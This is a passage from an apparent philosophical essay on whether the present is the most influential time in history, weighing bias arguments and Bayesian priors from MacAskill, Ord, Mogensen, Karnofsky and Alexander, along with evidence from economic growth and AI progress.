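Defenders of the hinge claim have most to say about the fourth premise. Nuclear weapons exist, and researchers can measure how well AI systems perform. Anyone can confirm these facts, however important they feel their own time is. Critics can reply that the facts support the hinge claim only when combined with a judgement of how much people can do about them now, and a comparison with what later generations will be able to do. Bias can affect both judgements. MacAskill adds that the arguments are informal and that, when he wrote, few outside critics had examined them in depth.

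Psychologists can't settle this dispute, because it is about how good the arguments are. To defend the fourth premise, a critic has to examine the case for value lock-in or a time of perils in detail, just as they would if they had never heard of cognitive bias. If that case is strong, the conclusion does not follow, even if the first three premises are true.

Someone who sets aside a judgement because it may be biased could still be highly confident if they have good independent evidence. People also shouldn't make the same correction twice. A researcher who has already halved her estimate because she distrusts her own sense of alarm doesn't need to halve it again when a critic tells her about salience.

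### A researcher who learns about her field

Almost every belief is partly caused by things that have nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen worried that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

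A researcher on extinction risk may have a similar worry when she learns that her field attracts people disposed to accept its conclusions. She could follow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that only the reasons for a belief matter. If her reasons are good, she can count herself lucky that her disposition led her to accept them. Vavova rejects this response because the volunteer with the puppy could say the same: "Pets do help, so I was lucky not to be in the group with the hidden cues."

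The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they point to something else, such as disagreement among well-informed people. On this view, the researcher should ask who disagrees with her and how much they know, rather than think about her disposition. She has a reason for doubt because the superforecasters heard the experts' arguments and stayed near 1 per cent, and the fact that a more cheerful person would never have entered her field adds no further reason.

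Vavova replies that if everyone had the same bias, nobody would disagree, but there would still be reason to doubt what everyone believed. Salience could be a bias that everyone shares.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not depend on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She contrasts this with a harsher rule, that people should revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. The harsher rule would undermine almost every belief, because nobody can show, without relying on any of their own beliefs, that they are not a brain in a vat being fed false experiences.

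Under the milder rule, it matters how the researcher entered her field. If she joined because she had read the arguments and concluded that the risk was high, she has reason to suspect that her estimate is too high, since readers who overestimated the risk were more likely to join. If she joined because a university was hiring epidemiologists, and formed her opinion later, she has less reason to suspect her estimate, although her colleagues may have influenced her. She might also learn that most people who heard the arguments and chose other careers did so because of the pay, not because they were unconvinced, which would give her less reason to worry that their absence skews opinion in the field.

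Some philosophers think that the same evidence can make more than one opinion rational. The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk distrusted long theoretical arguments more than the concerned participants did, and perhaps both attitudes were reasonable. If so, the researcher could say that her disposition merely led her to one reasonable opinion instead of another. But as Vavova points out, people can also fail to meet their own standards. If the researcher trusts long arguments only when they end in extinction, she is inconsistent, whichever attitude to such arguments is right.

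Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that an updated weather forecast may give you reason to be less confident of sunshine tomorrow without suggesting that you were unreasonable to expect it before. But learning that you are exhausted, that someone has drugged you or that other competent people disagree with you suggests that something may have gone wrong with your thinking. Christensen argues that the most rational response to such evidence can involve violating some ideal of rationality. For example, someone who has in fact judged everything perfectly can't tell that she has, so she should still become less confident than her original evidence warrants. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) note that this kind of evidence can lead people to revise even beliefs that they formed reliably.

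For Christensen, then, what matters is how reliable the researcher is, and learning about her field gives her only indirect evidence of that. *Formulating Independence* describes someone with more direct evidence, who draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that he is bad at statistical thinking. The closest such evidence about extinction researchers comes from the forecasting tournament, where experts have so far made predictions in their own fields about as accurately as superforecasters. The researcher therefore has no good reason to think she is worse than superforecasters at predicting the next few years, and she has very little evidence either way about her reliability on extinction.

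### When it is fair to accuse someone of bias

In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that accusing other people of bias is at least as likely to perpetuate biases as to help overcome them. Anyone can think of biases on both sides of a question. For example, supporters of colonising the moon may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike technology. People also notice biases against their own side much more readily than biases in its favour. In a study he cites, pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought that a video meant to be neutral favoured the other side.

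It is also unclear whose opinion to discount. In a debate about teachers' pay, a teacher has more to gain than a plumber but may be better informed. When King Edward was deciding whether to expel the Jews from England, it would have been wrong to ignore Jews' opinions just because they had a personal interest in the answer. An extinction researcher is like the teacher, since her career depends on the subject but she has also studied it for years. Alexander's last objection is that people often can't do much with an accusation of bias. When they look at their opinion again and it still seems right, they have to either give up something they believe or carry on as before.

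Alexander does think it fair to mention a bias when this gives someone surprising information, such as the fact that a drug's maker ran the trial, or when the critic can quantify the bias or suggest a less biased source. He would also listen to a trusted friend who raised the subject in private. Above all, he thinks people should look for biases in themselves and then seek out what they may have missed. He suspects he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books.

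The argument from salience is weak by these standards. People already know that they pay more attention to the present than to the 24th century, nobody has measured how much this affects judgements about eras, and there is no unaffected person to consult. The argument from self-selection is stronger. The tournament's organisers could count how many experts and superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meeting, and the superforecasters were an alternative source, though not a perfectly unbiased one.

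In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill says he dislikes dismissing arguments because of bias, and links to Alexander's essay. He still defends treating bias as a reason for caution, because it is so difficult to reason correctly about the distant future. He includes himself among those with a motive to exaggerate, which is the kind of self-criticism Alexander recommends. But he leaves out the disclaimer about dismissing arguments in the corresponding passage of his chapter. In both versions he concludes that the evidence for the hinge claim is "almost certainly a false positive", which is not far from dismissing it.

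He defends that conclusion by saying that we have "no reason to believe that we're very reliable" at judging the long-term significance of events. If he means that people should distrust any ability they can't prove they have, he is relying on something like the harsher rule that Vavova rejects. He also says that people have sometimes been badly wrong about such things, which could satisfy her milder rule, although his examples are anecdotes.

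MacAskill has a better reason to demand great reliability. The most influential people in a very long history must be rare, so most claims to be one of them will be false, even when good judges make them. He can therefore ask for much stronger evidence than he would for an ordinary claim without deciding whether any particular researcher is biased. But his argument then depends mainly on the low prior, and a reader who rejects that prior can accept everything he says about bias without sharing his conclusion.

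### Two people who hold the hinge claim

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both accept the hinge claim. Ruth follows the news and feels that events are reaching a decisive point. Daniel argues that companies will probably build, within 30 years, AI that surpasses humans at almost everything, that whoever controls it will be able to lock in their values, that people alive now can affect who that is, and that no later generation will have a comparable opportunity. Now suppose psychologists establish that in any ordinary decade, a third of people feel as Ruth does because the present is so much more vivid to them than other times.

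For Ruth, this is like learning about the red lamp. Her feeling was her only reason for the belief, and she could easily have had the same feeling in an ordinary decade, so she should return to roughly what she would think without that feeling. She hasn't learned that the hinge claim is false, and she could become confident again if she found a better reason.

Daniel has less cause to change his mind. The psychologists' finding has no bearing on how fast AI is improving, which people who dislike his conclusion can measure. It is more relevant to the third step, because people tend to give too much causal credit to whoever they are looking at, and to the fourth, because Daniel has to compare the present with centuries he can't picture. A reviewer who knew about salience would examine these two steps most closely. If Daniel can explain what would stop later generations from undoing the lock-in,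 it doesn't matter whether his interest in the subject began with a frightening film. If he can only say that he can't imagine how they would undo it, he has as much cause to change his mind as Ruth does.

It also matters whether anyone has checked the argument. If only Daniel's colleagues have read it, their approval adds little, because they may have entered the field for the same reasons he did. Reviewers from other fields would test it better, but they also live in the present and might all overlook the same possibility about the distant future.

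Daniel may also be mistaken about why he holds the belief. Suppose an engineer convinced him that AI would not surpass humans for another 300 years. If his argument about AI were really his reason, he should become much less confident that people alive now are among the most influential ever. If he remained just as confident and looked for a new argument about engineered diseases, he had probably been relying on the same feeling as Ruth, and the psychologists' finding would undermine his belief as much as hers.

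## How much confidence in a pivotal present should fall

Ruth and Daniel can't tell how far to lower their confidence until they know how confident they should be to begin with. MacAskill thinks the starting level should be so low that anyone who ends up confident has probably made a mistake, and he uses a pack of cards to explain why.

A fair shuffle of a 52-card pack gives every possible order the same chance, about 1 in 10⁶⁸. If the cards look random when dealt, you have no reason to doubt the shuffle, because no plausible alternative makes that exact order likely. If they come out sorted by suit and rank, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them, even though a fair shuffle is just as likely to produce that order. MacAskill calls a result like this "fishy" because a mistake could easily explain it.

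He thinks the hinge claim is fishy for the same reason, and puts the comparison as an inequality:

P(poor reasoning) × P(seems like the hinge | poor reasoning) ≫ P(correct reasoning) × P(seems like the hinge | correct reasoning)

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that she reasons well about questions like whether the present is the hinge of history. If she does, the present will seem to be the hinge only if it is, and she gives that a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. If she reasons badly, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will seem so anyway. The probability that she reasons badly and concludes that the present is the hinge is then 1 in 1,000, and the probability that she reasons well and concludes the same is 9 in a million. If she reaches that conclusion, bad reasoning is therefore about 110 times as likely as good reasoning to be behind it. In *Are we living at the most influential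 time in history?*, MacAskill remarks that he would not have suspected his reasoning if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

The inequality depends on the prior. If the same woman starts from 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100,000, the right side becomes 45 in 1,000, and good reasoning is 45 times as likely as bad. So fishiness gives no further reason for doubt to someone who already accepts the low prior, and little reason to someone who rejects it.

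### How low the prior is

In 2019 MacAskill set the end of time at a trillion years from now, roughly when the last stars will form, and gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting until then. This makes the expected number of future centuries at least a million. The last centuries have few people after them to influence, so he considered only the first tenth of these centuries, which gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most influential. He called the argument very rough. In March 2020 he added that he had worded it badly, and had meant that *if* civilisation lasts for n centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential is 1/n.

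In the chapter he counts people instead. He uses the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the whole population, past, present and future. A British person who knows nothing else about herself would then have a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being one of the thousand strongest people in the country. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. He also gives a more cautious illustration with only a hundred trillion people, which makes the chance 1 in 100 million.

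A high final probability would then require a very large Bayes factor, meaning evidence far more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000, and going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a medical trial result that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that by a common convention 100 counts as decisive.

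### The false-positive calculation

The medical-test arithmetic works for any prior. Let h be the prior for the hinge claim and f the false-positive rate, the chance that the present seems pivotal although it is not. Assume that the present is certain to seem pivotal if the claim is true. The probability that the claim is true and the present seems pivotal is then h. The probability that the claim is false and the present seems pivotal anyway is f(1 − h). Since the present does seem pivotal, the probability that the claim is true is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

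posterior = h / (h + f(1 − h))

The Bayes factor is 1/f. The table gives the results for three priors and three false-positive rates.

| Prior (h) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 34% | 9.5% |

The strength of the biases hardly matters to someone who accepts a prior of 1 in 100,000, because a pivotal present stays very improbable even if only one ordinary period in a hundred seems pivotal. Someone who starts at 1 in 20 should end up nearly confident if the biases are weak and seriously doubtful if they are strong.

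If every period seems pivotal whether or not it is, f is 1 and the posterior equals h, so even the worst possible bias in this model only returns people to their prior. Their confidence would fall below the prior only if the present were less likely to seem pivotal if it was than if it wasn't. That might happen if people at decisive moments usually failed to notice them, like the hunter-gatherer who could shape the human race without knowing it. But people who don't know what they could do are not very influential in MacAskill's sense, so it is reasonable to assume that the most influential people would see some evidence of their position.

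In 2019 MacAskill used f = 0.01 and got a Bayes factor of 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. He said this rate would be right if people had strong-seeming evidence of living at the hinge in only one of the past 100 centuries, and he called it conservative. His own list of momentous periods suggests a higher rate. Its main examples, from the time of Moses to the two world wars, fall in about seven of those centuries, which gives f = 0.07. At that rate, his prior rises to about 1 in 7,000, and a prior of 1 in 20 rises to about 43 per cent. But the 0.07 is only a guess, since few people in those seven centuries left any sign of having considered whether they lived at the hinge.

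The false-positive rate also depends on how one describes the evidence. The feeling that great events are under way is common, but weapons that could end civilisation have been invented only once. A fair rate has to include every kind of evidence that would have seemed equally convincing to the people who had it. The rate for nuclear weapons is therefore not close to zero just because they were unprecedented, since William Miller's mistaken calculation from the Book of Daniel was unprecedented too.

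MacAskill's final estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he said felt "very made-up and very unstable". The upper end requires a Bayes factor of about 1,000, ten times the figure in his calculation. He reached it by giving weight to general facts about the present, such as its fast economic growth.

### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its prior, and that he was "quite sure" a uniform prior was wrong. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so the chance of either happening in a given century should fall as one looks further ahead.

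Ord quantified this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. The rule initially assumes that every possible chance per period, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). That is 1/2 before any observations, 1/3 after one period without the event and 1/10 after eight.

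*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord thought it better to count people than centuries. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He preferred a variant of the rule based on a Jeffreys prior, which halves both chances. He concluded that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a prior like MacAskill's.

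MacAskill answered that the argument felt to him like a trick. If the first person who ever lived used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that she was the strongest person ever, she would get 50 per cent, even if she knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting at, say, the origin of mammals or the beginning of the information age. The probabilities also may not add up to 1. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives a total of ½ + (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅔ × ¼) = ¾. Finally, the rule seems to give the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values, a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of any values at all.

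Ord accepted that the rule needs adjusting when one event is a special case of another. He said he would use it only when the length of the future is very uncertain or when an early event rules out later ones, and not for strength or beauty when the total population is known. This answers the example of the strongest person, but it also limits how well the rule applies to influence. Unlike lock-in, which rules out a later lock-in, being influential does not prevent someone else from being more influential afterwards.

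MacAskill pointed out that he and Ord were estimating different things. Ord's rule gives the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whereas MacAskill's prior gives the chance that we are among the most influential people ever. Another commenter compared this with the difference between the first year anyone was called Steve and the year with the most Steves. The first Steve must come at the start of the name's history, but the peak could come at almost any time.

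For this reason, 1 in 20 is too high a prior for the hinge claim. It has to be multiplied by the chance that people now alive can affect the event and that a vast future follows. If that combined chance is one in five, the prior is 1 in 100, and with f = 0.1 the posterior falls from 34 per cent to about 9.

When asked how probable his prior made it that the most influential century had already happened, Ord answered "Quite high" and called this a problem that MacAskill's prior did not have. Counting in centuries, Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord said this reflected poorly on the prior but did not quite rule it out.

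Ord had earlier suggested that someone unsure which prior to use could mix them and still end up with a substantial probability. Another comment objected that 2,000 centuries without a decisive event should make that person trust Ord's prior much less. Ord agreed that this could reduce or remove the advantage he had claimed. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Ord's rule, counting people, and to a fixed chance of 1 in 100,000 per period. If she averages the two answers today, she gets about a 2.3 per cent chance of a decisive event in the next century. If she instead sets the equal weights at the beginning of history and then learns that 20 periods have passed without such an event, her confidence in Ord's rule falls to about 4.5 per cent, and the chance of the event falls to about 0.2 per cent.

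A uniform prior also fits some of history poorly. One commenter noted that reasoning like MacAskill's would have made it seem absurdly unlikely that humans would reach the Moon within their first million years. Another replied that priors like Ord's would have made it seem unlikely that reaching the Moon would take so long.

### Short futures and long ones

Mogensen makes a different objection to the low prior. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1/N. Nobody knows N, so the overall chance is the average of 1/N across the possible futures, which can be much greater than 1 divided by the average N. For example, if N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000, the average N is about 500,000, but the average of 1/N is about 1 in 20.

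In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. This alone makes our chance of being among the million most influential people at least 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude greater than one in a million trillion.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that humanity soon dies out. We would then be among the most influential of the remaining people only because so few remained, and the hinge claim would be false because it requires a very long future. Mogensen therefore suggests that a defender need only claim that the *expected* future population is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of early extinction and closer to what Parfit meant. His objection defends Parfit's view against MacAskill's calculation, but it doesn't make the hinge claim, as MacAskill words it, any more probable.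 Even a prior of 1 in 77,000 would give a posterior of only about 0.13 per cent with f = 0.01.

Mogensen also argues that, when deciding whether to spend or save, we should compare our influence only with that of people alive now or in the future, because nobody can send money to the past.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, asks how good the evidence must be before people should take seriously a forecast that AI will bring a "qualitatively different future" this century. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced several of the reports he relies on. He gives a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another, and admits that he hesitated over the idea because most centuries can't be the most important.

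He begins with priors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, depending on when human history starts, and below 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But he thinks it reasonable to expect people to launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give them a 10 per cent chance of doing so within the next 100. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for that launch. He says this leaves his own estimate about 100 times too high before he considers any further evidence.

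The gap is slightly larger when calculated with odds. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 180, and getting to 30 per cent takes about 430. To reach 15 per cent, evidence that is certain to appear in the most important century must appear in fewer than one in 180 of the others. This standard is demanding, but far easier to meet than a Bayes factor of 10 million.

Karnofsky thinks several facts help to close the gap. One is that people have been trying to build AI only since about 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort up to that point. An Open Philanthropy report based on little more than the length and scale of that effort estimated an 8 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. These figures cover only the technology's arrival, and a century could have a revolutionary technology without being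 the most important century.

Karnofsky also warns against reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they were not in it, unless they had overwhelming evidence that they were. MacAskill's method might do this. Suppose there are 100,000 centuries and one is the most influential. If 1 per cent of the others also appear to be the most influential (f = 0.01), there will be about 1,000 false cases. If people in all 1,001 centuries give the claim a 0.1 per cent chance, their estimates will be accurate on average, although people in the one true case will be badly misled. A method that made them confident would also make people in the other 1,000 overconfident, unless they could find evidence that distinguished the true case. Karnofsky's warning is therefore a better reason to act on small probabilities than to raise them.

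### DeBoer and Alexander on counting time

DeBoer estimated the chance of living at a special time as the share of human history that one lifetime occupies, about 0.03 per cent on his assumptions. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that this method is right only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. The chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now depends more on the share of all people who have ever lived who are alive today, about 7 per cent. For inventions and new weapons, he thinks the best measure is how much technological and economic progress has taken place.

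Adjusted for inflation, world output rose from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's lifetime. Alexander calculated that two-thirds of all growth happened in those years in absolute terms, and about 20 per cent in proportional terms, which count each doubling equally. DeBoer had objected that technological progress slowed sharply around 1970. In response, Alexander looked at productivity instead and estimated from a graph that deBoer's lifetime still included 15 to 35 per cent of the total increase.

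Alexander settled on a 15 per cent chance that the most exciting technological advance in history so far would happen during such a lifetime. He doubled this to about 30 per cent for the "singularity", which he defined as an economic change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because there have already been two changes of this size. He also suggested perhaps 7 per cent for an apocalypse, but said he did not know how to calculate that properly.

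These estimates are a stronger reply to deBoer than to MacAskill. They compare the present with the past, and people living after thousands more years of growth could make the same calculation about their own time. A change as great as the industrial revolution might also leave later generations with plenty to decide, as that one did.

Alexander argues more generally that priors are "easy-come, easy-go". The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 per cent, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be almost certain of having been born there. Ordinary observations often have enormous Bayes factors, so a low prior is no reason to ignore evidence. The sign is strong evidence because hardly anyone sees it from a ward in another city. Someone who thinks they have equally strong evidence that their own time is pivotal needs to show that people in other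 centuries would not have seen the same thing.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a feeling

In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wonders how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity". He says that AI has already changed his life and is starting to change his company greatly. He may know things that outsiders don't, but readers can't tell how much of his impression comes from that knowledge and how much from being surrounded by AI at work. A graph of world output doesn't have this problem, because its figures don't depend on whether anyone feels that history is at a turning point.

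MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for the next 10,000 years, it would then produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Since that can't happen, the present rate must belong to a short period of history. Karnofsky puts the limit on such growth at about 8,000 more years.

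If particular technologies decide the future, people are more likely to come across one of them during fast growth, when they are inventing things quickly. MacAskill says that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10 per cent equally among 100 centuries gives each of them 1 in 1,000, an estimate that doesn't rely on anyone's own sense of the present. This is Karnofsky's figure and a hundred times MacAskill's prior from 2019.

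However, growth figures do not show which of the 100 centuries is the important one. People can also choose evidence in a biased way, even when every figure is correct. Every century is unusual in some respect, so someone who already believes theirs is special can look until they find something unusual about it. MacAskill adds that rapid change may make people who care about the distant future less influential, because it ruins long-term plans.

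Living on one planet is another fact anyone can check. Today's population is small compared with that of a civilisation spread across many stars, so any sum of money is a larger share of the total. People can also communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone else, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. MacAskill thinks this should considerably raise our estimate of how pivotal the present is, but he expects people to stay mainly on Earth for perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation that filled the solar system could exchange messages within hours.

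Some evidence against a pivotal present also doesn't depend on anyone being biased. MacAskill argues that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, accepted slavery as natural and had no idea how long humanity might last. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2400 should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

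Mogensen replies that this argument mainly compares the present with earlier times and does little to show that people in 1500 were more influential than people in 1400. It could therefore suggest that the present is exceptional, rather than part of a long-term rise in influence. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* questions the moral part of the argument. Societies closer to our own may seem to have better values only because they think more as we do. If so, we have less reason to expect our descendants to spend money as we would wish.

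### What AI has added since 2020

In 2020 MacAskill wrote that the arguments for value lock-in and the time of perils were "merely informal" and generally didn't rely on data or on extrapolating trends. This is no longer true of the part of the case about AI's abilities. AI has since made measurable progress in mathematics and programming, some of it faster than experts had forecast. Researchers choose which tasks to test, but others can repeat the tests.

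This evidence helps with the growth argument's weakest point, which is that growth alone can't distinguish this century from the 80 centuries after it. A trend towards AI that surpasses humans soon would single out the next few decades. It would also make it more likely that people alive now will live to see AI surpass humans.

In *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) points out that AI could become capable enough to have seemed like magic to earlier generations and still not change the world very much. The dangers of an extremely powerful AI also need not appear as soon as AI surpasses humans. Sempere compares this with the industrial revolution, which transformed the world but not beyond people's ability to adapt.

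Karnofsky's own estimates show how much depends on these later steps. In 2021 he gave a two-thirds chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three figures gives about 17 per cent. If progress in AI made its arrival this century certain but left the other two estimates unchanged, the result would rise only to 25 per cent. A defender of the hinge claim would still have to show that people alive now could influence the outcome, and that no later generation would have a better chance.

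MacAskill's view has changed a lot since 2020. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. 80,000 Hours described him as "wrong(ish)" about the hinge of history in its heading for the discussion. He contrasted expecting broad trends to continue, as he did in his earlier work, with studying how a particular development works, even if this leads to a surprising prediction. He had informally kept track of which method did better, and thought the second had repeatedly been right, for example about the early spread of Covid-19, the timing of vaccines, solar power and AI.

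An informal tally is easy to get wrong in the way MacAskill's earlier work describes, because people who remember successful forecasts may forget the failures. The specialists who wrongly expected cheap green hydrogen by 2024 or assemblers by 2010 had also studied how a particular technology worked. MacAskill said he wished he had kept score more formally, and that superforecasters did not share many of his present views.

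He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the tally. Companies are increasing their spending on AI so fast that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expects more progress towards human-level AI in the next five to ten years than in any other decade. This is a good reason to think the period is special for AI research. Concluding that it is the most influential period in a very long future still requires the later steps, and he did not give a new probability for the hinge claim in that answer.

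### Acting on a low probability

In 2019 MacAskill thought it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hinge claim were true, whether they gave the claim a 30 per cent chance or only 0.1 per cent. He expected this probability to matter more for how they divided their money between reducing present risks and saving for later.

The right division also depends on *how much* more influential the present would be, not only on its rank. Suppose a donor gives the hinge claim a 1 per cent chance, and expects a saved pound to do twice as much good as a pound spent in an ordinary period, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim being true would mean that a pound spent today does ten times as much good as in an ordinary period, the expected value of spending it is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1, or about 1.1, so she should save. If the multiple were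 a thousand, the expected value would be about 11, and she should spend. With large enough stakes, the same calculation could justify almost anything, even at a tiny probability, and MacAskill lists how to evaluate such cases among the unsolved problems of ethics.

The donor can spend some money now and invest the rest. A commenter on the 2019 post argued that because the best opportunities run out as people fund them, a time with ten times the usual influence might justify ten times the usual spending, but not spending everything. The commenter added that most of the money connected with effective altruism was already invested.

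*Some initial thoughts* reaches a similar conclusion without astronomical numbers. If altruists can pass on resources for only about a thousand years, and should spend them during one 20-year period in that time, the prior chance that we are in that period is 1 in 50. This is low enough to justify scepticism about arguments that we are in it, but high enough to justify spending something now. The chance would be higher if there were several such periods.

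Some work could be worth doing now even if the hinge lies centuries away. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend making it harder for a few people to seize extreme power and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. They argue that people can't leave all such problems to future AI systems. Preventing extinction would also benefit those who prefer to save, because a fund for people in 2400 is useless if nobody is alive to spend it.
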